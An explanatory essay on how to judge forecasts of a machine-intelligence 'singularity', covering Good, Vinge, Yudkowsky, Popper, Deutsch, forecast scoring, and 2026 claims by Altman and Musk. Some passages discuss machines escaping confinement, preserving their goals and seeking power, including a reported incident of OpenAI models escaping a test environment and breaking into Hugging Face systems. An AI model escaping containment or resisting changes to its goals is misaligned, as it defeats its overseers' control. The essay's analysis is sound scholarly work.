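# How to evaluate forecasts of radical change from machine intelligence

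## What these forecasts claim

Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have forecast that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves. They expect society to then change at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and much faster. This forecast is the transformation claim. Many of them also make an unpredictability claim, that people today cannot foresee what the changed world will be like. People usually call the subject "the singularity", and much of the difficulty in judging these forecasts arises because that term covers both claims and several others.

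The vocabulary has spread from science fiction to the people who run AI companies. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes two of them in order to disagree. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and four months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said we had already passed it. (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape.) A reader could not tell from these two remarks alone what observation would settle the dispute.

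### Von Neumann's remark

The idea is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction, applied it to technology in general and then to thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the movement.

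The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live. The trend seemed, Ulam wrote, to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. That sentence is the only record of the remark, and it is Ulam's paraphrase, since he put quotation marks around von Neumann's words in the sentence before it but not around this one. It does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving finite values, and near an "essential" singularity the function does not settle towards any value, including infinity. Ulam did not explain whether either man had the technical sense in mind.

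Von Neumann set out his own view more clearly in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), published two years before his death. He argued that each advance in energy, control and communication had spread human operations over a larger area, and that the Earth had little area left. He expected the resulting crisis to deepen until 1980 and wrote that nobody could say what state of affairs would follow. In a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he added that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong, even for lesser technologies. He was claiming that the effects of technology are hard to predict, and his claim does not involve thinking machines. His own forecasts partly support it. Ulam testified that von Neumann foresaw the political events leading to the Second World War, and the course of the war itself, amazingly well,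 but wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely almost as soon as the war was over.

### Good's argument

Machines entered the story separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the thought to a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed it into a few sentences, which unpack as follows:

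1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
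5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition once somebody has built the machine. (Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.) The argument depends mainly on step 4, because "better" leaves open how much better, and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who defends a version of the argument, uses a comparison with nuclear fission to state the missing condition exactly. He holds that the process runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each improvement triggers 0.9 others, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, and the process dies out. If each triggers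 1.1, then after fifty rounds a single round produces roughly 117 improvements, and the number is still climbing. Good's premises do not establish whether the true figure is above or below one.

There can also be more than one figure. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent analysis, distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology, and chip production. Progress could keep accelerating in one loop while it stalls in another. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round requires training a new model, while the production loop has the longest because each round requires building factories.

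Klainerman doubts that anyone has shown such a loop. He grants that some systems now improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. But he sees a wide gap between improving components under human direction and a process that sustains itself. He compares closing that gap to making a living system from ordinary chemicals, which chemists have been trying to do for seventy years. The comparison is a fair warning that having the parts doesn't mean having the process. It doesn't provide an estimate of Yudkowsky's number, however, so step 4 remains unproven rather than refuted.

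Good wrote that an intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way", according to the text reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth. He was claiming both that society will be transformed and that we cannot imagine how, two claims that later writers run together. He did guess about the early stages, however. In his summary, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and declined to guess only at the principles that later machines, designed by machines, would use.

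### Vinge's wall

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. He argued that competition would ensure this, because any government that banned such work would only give others the advantage. He allowed that greater-than-human intelligence might be impossible, in which case progress in hardware would level off.

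Vinge argues for a break with the past by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tries out solutions in the world itself. People can try out solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. In Vinge's view, machines that do this faster still would open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He says science fiction writers who took care with technical detail were the first to feel this. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached it soon, at "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge says he can offer only analogies for the months after the event.

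Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from ours in more than speed, as ours differs from a dog's. The opaque wall depends on strongly superhuman minds, because people can at least begin to imagine a faster version of themselves.

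Vinge's statements differ on how much can be known about what follows the singularity. In a 1995 interview, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called things beyond it "completely unknowable." Ten years later, in notes for a conference talk, he made the much weaker claim that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable" than the results of earlier advances (Vinge, 2005). In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself nearer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the event, and remarked that a goldfish could not understand the interview. The 1993 essay fits the weaker wording better, since several of its paragraphs describe what minds might be like afterwards, exchanging thoughts at very high speed and having pieces of themselves copied and merged.

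Nielsen, a physicist, breaks Vinge's forecast into three steps. First, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans. Second, those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves. Third, the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The size of the change and whether anyone could recognise its result in advance are both part of the third step, but they need separate evidence.

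### Three schools under one name

By 2007, people used the word "singularity" in so many ways that Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

Accelerating change is the school of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil concedes that every single technology levels off, but argues that a succession of technologies, each building on the last, still gives steady exponential growth overall. On that basis he dates the singularity to the mid-2040s.

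Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim adds that nobody can predict that future at all, because a forecaster would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

Yudkowsky belongs to Good's school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop becomes a runaway process, moving at the speed of electronics rather than nerve cells, until it reaches physical limits.

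The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Somebody who extends Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to make predictions for 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon school holds that such predictions are impossible, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress will become faster than Moore's law predicts. So another decade of steady doubling would support Kurzweil's strong claim without showing whether Vinge's is true.

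None of the three requires a singularity in the mathematical sense. *The Singularity May Never Be Near (2016)* raises this as its first quibble, noting that many proponents argue only for exponential growth and that an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Vinge agreed that nothing need become infinite. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules change, and from physics the idea of a place that outsiders cannot see into. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I (2016)* similarly distinguishes accounts based on a discontinuity, for which the event horizon is the natural picture, from accounts based on measured acceleration.

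Forecasts also differ in confidence. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in transformation, who think it is inevitable, from "weak" believers, who think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. If transformation doesn't arrive by a predicted date, that counts far more against the strong view than the weak one.

### Two claims, four possibilities

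For an evaluator, the most useful distinction is between the transformation claim and the unpredictability claim. Either can be true without the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, starts from a vast transformation and lists problems it would bring, including seizures of power by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, and disputes over the rights of digital beings. Both claims can also be false. In one of the four scenarios in Vinge's 2005 talk, hardware levels off for good and programmers spend their careers digging through old software.

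| | People today can foresee the outcome in outline | People today cannot foresee the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine intelligence transforms society** | The list of problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | The opaque wall in Vinge's 1993 essay |
| **Machine intelligence does not transform society** | Levelled-off hardware and old software, in Vinge's 2005 talk | The crisis of a crowded planet, as von Neumann described it in 1955 |

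The columns differ only by degree, since even the list in the top left-hand cell includes technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. The table is still useful for sorting evidence. Fast growth in what machines can do is mainly evidence about the rows, while a long history of wrong guesses about technology is mainly evidence about the columns. The table also helps identify a common inconsistency on each side. A believer who insists that nobody can know anything about the world after the change can't consistently promise that it will be good or terrible. A doubter who replies that nobody can predict the future has also given a reason not to confidently deny that the change will happen.

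### Why such forecasts are hard to judge

The transformation claim concerns one event, so there are no earlier trials from which to count a frequency, and there will be no second attempt. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain, by contrast, learns the result the next day and then forecasts again. Someone who forecasts transformation may also die before the result is known. Adams died in 1918, more than a century before his curve was due to go vertical.

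People also disagree about what the event is. Good's machine must far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Fisher and Severini use the now common term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and a machine could meet that standard decades before it met Good's. The word "singularity" is also used loosely. The forum retrospective *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* concluded that "a slow rolling singularity" was already under way, and a commenter replied that there was no singularity at this point. The two could have agreed about every fact and meant different things by the word.

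Forecasts of radical change can be hard to evaluate because the outcome may not fit the evaluator's concepts. For example, a forecast of population size assumes that people can be counted. If minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, as Vinge imagined, there is no clear way to count them, and the forecast is neither right nor wrong. If the change kills everyone, nobody will be left to evaluate the forecast.

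### Probabilities and how to score them

Nobody can be certain about such an event, so a serious forecaster states a probability. A single forecast of 20% is neither right nor wrong, whatever happens, but a collection of forecasts can be good or bad. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, events given 70% about 70% of the time, and so on.

Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. The usual measure that also rewards knowledge is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For each question, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the difference. The score is the average of the squares:

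Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In an invented example of what the score measures, five of ten days begin cloudy, and it rains on three of those five and on none of the others.

- Ada says 30% every day. Her score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.
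- Ben says 60% on cloudy days and 0% on clear ones. His score is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12.
- Cleo says 100% on cloudy days and 0% on clear ones. Her score is (2 × 1²) / 10 = 0.20.

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben scores much better because he has noticed the clouds. Cleo has noticed them too, but loses nearly all the benefit through overconfidence. Bluffing also worsens a forecaster's expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

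Now suppose Ada and Ben forecast a single question, whether machine intelligence will transform society by some agreed date. Ada says 10% and Ben says 60%. If it happens, Ada scores 0.81 and Ben 0.16. If it does not, Ada scores 0.01 and Ben 0.36. Either result is weak evidence about who judged better, because the score is reliable only over many questions. An event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten.

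An evaluator therefore has to test the claim indirectly, and the order of the steps matters. The evaluator starts with what anyone could foresee about a world containing smarter machines, because that limits which questions are worth asking, and then words the claim so that it can fail. The next step is to check the claim against the growth curves that supposedly run to infinity, then against present economic data, and then against the records of the people who make such forecasts. Some of the forecasts may never be settled, and those need their own scoring method. The evaluator needs all of this before forming a probability, and before deciding what to do if no probability deserves trust.

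## What can and cannot be foreseen

Two arguments give reason to think that people today can foresee little about a world with smarter machines, but neither shows that they can foresee nothing. If they could foresee nothing, testing forecasts of that world would be pointless. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued from the way knowledge grows, and his argument would apply even if nobody ever built a thinking machine. Vinge argued from the gap between a lesser mind and a greater one.

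### Popper on future knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for any theory that claims to find laws of historical development and to foretell the next stages of history from them. Marxism was his chief example. He had long thought historicism a poor method, and in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced that he could now refute it on logical grounds. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives his outline, which runs as follows:

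1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. It follows that no scientific theory of historical development can support historical prediction.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible, and collapses.

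The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper thought it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If someone had explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He granted that this was not a proof but said he had developed one, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. The proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Popper extended the result to societies of predictors, concluding that no society can foresee its own future knowledge.

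That extension matters for machine intelligence. A fast enough machine might work out on Monday what human chemists would otherwise discover over the following year. But the society would then include the machine, and nobody could say on Monday what the machine itself would know a year later.

Step 2 is strongest when it concerns the content of a discovery. People can often predict that a question will be answered, and roughly when, without knowing the answer. The geneticists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 did not know the sequence, but they expected to need about fifteen years to find it, and they announced completion in 2003. They could plan this way because they already had a method and mainly needed to apply it at scale, whereas a discovery that depends on an idea nobody has had yet can't be scheduled like this.

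AI researchers disagree about which kind of discovery machine intelligence requires. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They say the central dispute in forecasting AGI is arguably whether more computing power and data will be enough, or whether somebody must first invent a fundamentally new approach. Popper's argument has much more force if a new approach is needed.

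Popper wrote that his conclusion rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. It still allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, similarly distinguishes scientific prediction, which tests a theory, from prophecy, which states unconditionally what will happen. Some defenders of Marx use the same distinction when they reply that he described tendencies and did not think them inevitable, an objection that Mises Wire reports and sets aside.

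The limit still allows some long-range forecasts. People who will be sixty in 2060 are already alive, so a demographer can estimate their number now, though changes in medicine or a catastrophe could make the estimate wrong. By contrast, Vinge's prediction that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 depends almost entirely on what researchers learn. Popper's argument therefore counts against the dates in the transformation claim at least as much as it supports the unpredictability claim.

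### Predicting a stronger player

Vinge came to his argument through a failed story. He had written about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence and wanted to follow it with a story about the first amplified human. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalled that the editor John Campbell rejected a similar attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot write the thoughts of a character much cleverer than the author.

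The reference site Arbital generalized this in *Vinge's Principle*, which holds that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So programmers who build a machine that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

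Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that it leaves anyone helpless. He uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the resulting state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a player's moves and more sure of the result as the player gets stronger. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to guess different moves for the two men in the same position, so his belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but can confidently predict that they will arrive.

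The standard chess rating system, Elo, lets us put numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 400 points, E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. (This is not quite the chance of winning. To give invented figures, 85% wins and 12% draws would produce the same score.)

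Suppose an observer guesses each of the stronger player's next 40 moves, with an independent 50% chance of being right each time. The chance of getting all 40 right is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. To have even a 50% chance of predicting the whole sequence, the observer would need about a 98.3% chance of being right on each move. An observer who knows only the two ratings can therefore forecast the score well but has practically no chance of predicting all the moves.

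Somebody can know how a process will end without knowing the steps. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down your probabilities for Deep Blue's next move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each machine's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue surprises you, its search probably found something you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You expect different results because you know how each machine selects its moves. No list of probabilities for single moves can contain that knowledge, because you cannot calculate all the ways the game might go.

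### Where chess stops being a guide

The chess example shows that people can predict something about the results of a greater mind's actions even when they cannot predict the actions. It does not show what smarter machines would do to the world, because people have information in chess that they lack outside it.

The most important missing item is the goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict Kasparov's win because, "within the confines of the chess board", he knows what Kasparov wants. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist Deutsch (2019) argues that nobody could count on knowing what an AGI wants, by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to, abandon a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent a different game. In his view, a thinker's goals are ideas like any others, and the thinker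 revises them along the way. Many AI theorists instead expect a capable machine to protect whatever goals it has, since a successor with different goals would not pursue them. Even if they are right, an observer still has to find out what those goals are, and several machines with conflicting goals might produce a result that none of them aimed at.

Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves. In simple games, such a limit can remove a stronger mind's advantage. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can't beat a person who knows the basic strategy. This holds only while the machine is confined to the board. If it could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the simplicity of the game would no longer protect that opponent.

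In the wider world, a stronger mind may also use facts that others lack. Somebody in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because seeing why it works requires later physics. In this case Vinge's argument overlaps with Popper's, because the observer lacks knowledge that nobody around them has.

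Finally, chess has an agreed way of scoring, and an Elo rating summarises many earlier games. No machine has a rating for changing a civilisation, and people do not agree on what would count as a win. The chess analogy therefore cannot supply a figure like 0.91 for this debate.

Yudkowsky imagines finding a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Hard metal pipes and superconducting cables would suggest that its makers wanted to move material and energy efficiently, whatever they wanted them for. He connects this with "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. An evaluator can use this idea to predict that if a system pursues large goals competently, it will probably seek energy and computing power. The prediction doesn't hold if the system has only small goals or none, so the evaluator also needs separate evidence about what people are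 building.

### Understanding later and foreseeing now

Vinge's comparison with animals suggests a limit on understanding as well as prediction. A dog could not understand its owner's tax return even if somebody explained it. If machines could be that far above people, the future might be permanently beyond human comprehension.

Deutsch denies that such a gap can open. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory, and that technology can supply both. Following Popper, he also argues that every thinker, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising the guesses. Some of Vinge's critics similarly argued that his goldfish fails to understand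 an interview because it cannot handle abstractions at all, whereas people can.

Critics reply that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A reader commenting on Arbital pointed out that somebody could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact moves, but that person might finish with no idea why the moves were good. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* imagines building a gigantic computer to simulate a human being down to the smallest physical scale, and says that even its builder would not understand the simulation in the ordinary sense. Universality shows that people could reproduce a machine's thoughts, but to show that they could also understand them, Deutsch needs his further claim about how all thinkers create knowledge. That claim is more open to dispute than the theory of computation.

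A machine's speed could also make its actions hard to foresee. Vinge argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, a machine would do a thousand years of human thinking in just under nine hours. People might be able to follow all of it in principle but have no chance of doing so before it took effect. Deutsch answers that the same hardware would speed up human thought, so the outcome depends on whether people get those improvements as early as machines do.

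If Deutsch is right, people could understand the changed world once they had the explanations, but it doesn't follow that they could foresee it. A school pupil can learn the structure of DNA in an afternoon, but the best biologist of 1850 could not have foreseen it. Deutsch himself writes that there is no way to prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. He therefore agrees with Popper about prediction, although he disagrees with Vinge about comprehension. His objection does not refute the claim that people today cannot foresee the result. The stronger claim that people could never understand it needs a separate argument, because unpredictability does not imply it.

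### Outcomes that nobody can value in advance

Someone might foresee an outcome accurately and still be unable to tell whether it would be good. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using choices such as whether to have a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about.

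The usual rule for rational choice is to give each outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that people cannot assign these values when an experience is transformative in two ways: they cannot imagine it beforehand, and it will change their preferences. Would-be parents, for example, cannot imagine what having their own child will be like, and they do not know whether to judge it by their present preferences or their later ones. Better probabilities do not solve this problem. If an outcome has a 50% chance of occurring and is worth somewhere between −10 and +10, while the alternative is worth 0, the expected value could be anywhere between −5 and +5, so the chooser does not know whether to want it.

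One case in Vinge's essay closely fits Paul's description. Vinge supposed that people might achieve something like immortality. He thought a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow. The later being would be everything the original was and vastly more, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that communicate slowly.

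One objection to Paul is that people can rely on testimony. Would-be parents can ask parents, though the answers come from people whose preferences have already changed, and nobody can testify about an unprecedented change. A stronger objection is that people can judge some outcomes without experiencing them. Nobody needs to live through a famine to know that it would be bad, and human extinction would leave nobody to experience what followed. Paul's argument therefore casts doubt on verdicts about strange ways of living, including promises that people would love them, but much less doubt on the judgement that a plain disaster is worth avoiding.

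Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like. That may be reasonable for someone choosing only for themselves, but it is harder to defend when some people would be choosing for others who do not want to find out.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People hear social forecasts and act on them, which can affect the outcome, whereas the movement of a planet does not depend on what astronomers publish about it. A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about what it predicts, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts.

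Moore's law is the best-known example in computing. It started as an observation about chips, and it held for so long partly because the industry built its plans around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's description of it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The American industry association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies and governments coordinate their investment.

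Forecasts of machine intelligence can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Alarming forecasts may also provoke regulation that changes development in ways nobody intended. Vinge claims that competition makes the outcome inevitable, and anyone who believes him has a reason to build such a machine before rivals do.

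This can cause a lot of trouble. Suppose a respected forecaster announces a probability that machine intelligence will transform society by some date. If the probability is high enough, investors fund the work in one case and governments restrict it in the other, and nobody else responds in either case.

| Announced probability | True probability if investors respond | True probability if governments respond |
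|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 30% or more | 70% | 10% |

If investors respond to the forecast, announcements of 10% and 70% are both exactly right, so two forecasters who strongly disagreed could each be accurate in the world their own announcement produced. If governments respond instead, no announcement is right, because any figure below 30% makes the true probability 60% and any other figure makes it 10%.

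The second case depends on the sudden jump at 30%. If the true probability changes without jumps as the announced one changes, at least one announced probability will equal the true probability it produces. For example, if announcing p leads to a true probability of 0.8 − 0.6p, the forecaster can announce 50% and be right. Finding that number requires a good model of how people will react, which may be harder to build than a model of the technology.

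Past forecasts are hard to judge when people acted on them, because a warning that leads people to avert the danger looks like a false alarm. A forecaster can reduce this problem by stating the condition, for instance that transformation has a given probability if governments do not restrict the work. Such a forecast can be tested fairly only if the condition holds. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a different reason. A decision-maker cannot tell from a bare 20% whether any available action would change it.

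### What remains usable

We can know some things about the future without guessing what people or machines will discover, and the best established of these come from physics. Nothing yet observed carries a signal faster than light, so a machine on Earth, however intelligent, would wait at least six minutes for a reply from Mars. A computer that erases information at room temperature must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. These limits rule out infinite speed or power, but they are far from anything people would notice in daily life and leave room for enormous change.

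Physics also limits what any mind can predict. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about 5. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or roughly 240 million, so an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks. After that, nobody can predict where the ball will go. An instrument that measured a million times more finely would add only eight or nine bounces. A superintelligent machine would face the same limit, but a limit on prediction does not always limit control. The machine might rebuild the table so that the ball has only one way to roll.

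Physical limits set an upper bound on what technology can achieve. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes a way to set a lower bound, which he calls exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a device that nobody can yet build, using only well-established physics and leaving generous margins for error. If the analysis shows that the device would work, future technology can achieve at least that much. The technology that is eventually built will probably look different and perform better. This method avoids Popper's objection because its conclusion rests on present knowledge and does not require guessing future discoveries.

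Space flight illustrates the method well. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of rockets that included the equation

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the change in speed, vₑ the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass with fuel and m₁ the mass without it. With modern figures of about 9.4 km/s to reach orbit and 4.4 km/s for hydrogen and oxygen exhaust, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one. That is difficult to build but not absurd. A careful reader could have concluded that space flight was possible more than fifty years before the first satellite. The equation would not have told that reader who would launch it, or when, or why.

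A lower bound on what future technology can do is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, disputed Drexler's best-known proposal, machinery that builds products by placing molecules precisely. He argued that chemistry does not allow that degree of control. Nobody disputes the lower bound for machine intelligence in the same way, because the human brain shows that matter can produce human-level intelligence on about 20 watts. The brain's example does not show that engineers will build such a machine, or how far above the human level intelligence can go.

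The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that predictability is a matter of degree and differs from one aspect of the future to another. He gives the example of a traveller whose position an hour after setting out may be hard to predict, although her position at the end of the journey is easy to predict. Similarly, it might be easier to predict whether machines will ever surpass people than whether they will do so within ten years. The comparison has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's drive to the airport, because it assumes a known destination, while civilisation has none and could end early. Bostrom's point still gives an evaluator a reason to judge a forecast's direction separately from its date. He also counts being able to rule out even one scenario as a degree of predictability.

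Bostrom also argues that people who give up prediction and try to prepare for anything still need forecasts. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and building resilient institutions requires some idea of what they will have to withstand. Rough forecasts are often enough for preparation.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. They rate a signal by how consistent and independent it is, so a robust signal can still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Computing power, for example, may be necessary for a capability without being enough to produce it.

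### Hoping and fearing without foresight

Critics often argue that people who call the future unknowable cannot then hope for it or fear it. This criticism is correct for the most extreme version of the unpredictability claim. If someone's beliefs about the outcome would be the same whether or not people built the machines, and however carefully they built them, that person would have no reason to prefer one course of action over another based on its distant results.

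In 1993, Vinge assumed that present choices make some later outcomes more likely than others. He wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make the outcome less hostile, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify. He named human extinction as one possibility, but also thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He argued that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. He looked for a safer route in closer links between people and computers, but worried that these would create a sinister elite.

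The mere possibility of harm is not enough to justify fear, though a defender of the extreme version could argue that it is. People sensibly avoid drinking from an unlabelled bottle because they know that some bottles contain poison and that the label usually shows which. Someone who knew nothing about bottles would have no more reason to avoid this one than to drink from it.

The better arguments about machine intelligence rely on premises about the future. One argument for fear is that human life needs a narrow range of temperature, air and food, so most large changes made without regard for people would harm them. This assumes that the changes will be made that way. One argument for hope is that the growth of knowledge has, on the whole, made human lives longer and healthier, and may continue to do so. This assumes that the benefits will continue to reach people. Whether either premise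 holds depends partly on what the builders aim for and how well they control the result, and people can already gather evidence about both.

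## Stating the claim so that it can fail

On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk wrote much the same in a post (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A few days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

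Neither remark came with a definition, so reporters supplied their own, and any one of these could be met without the others. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as AI surpassing humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict how the technology will advance.

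Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the people claiming we had reached it had never defined it. As far as he knew, nobody else had even asked for a definition. He tried several definitions himself and found that none had been met. Technology had not escaped human control, since people could still switch the systems off. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines through brain implants, but this had not happened. Good's definition requires a machine that can far surpass every person at everything, and no machine could do that.

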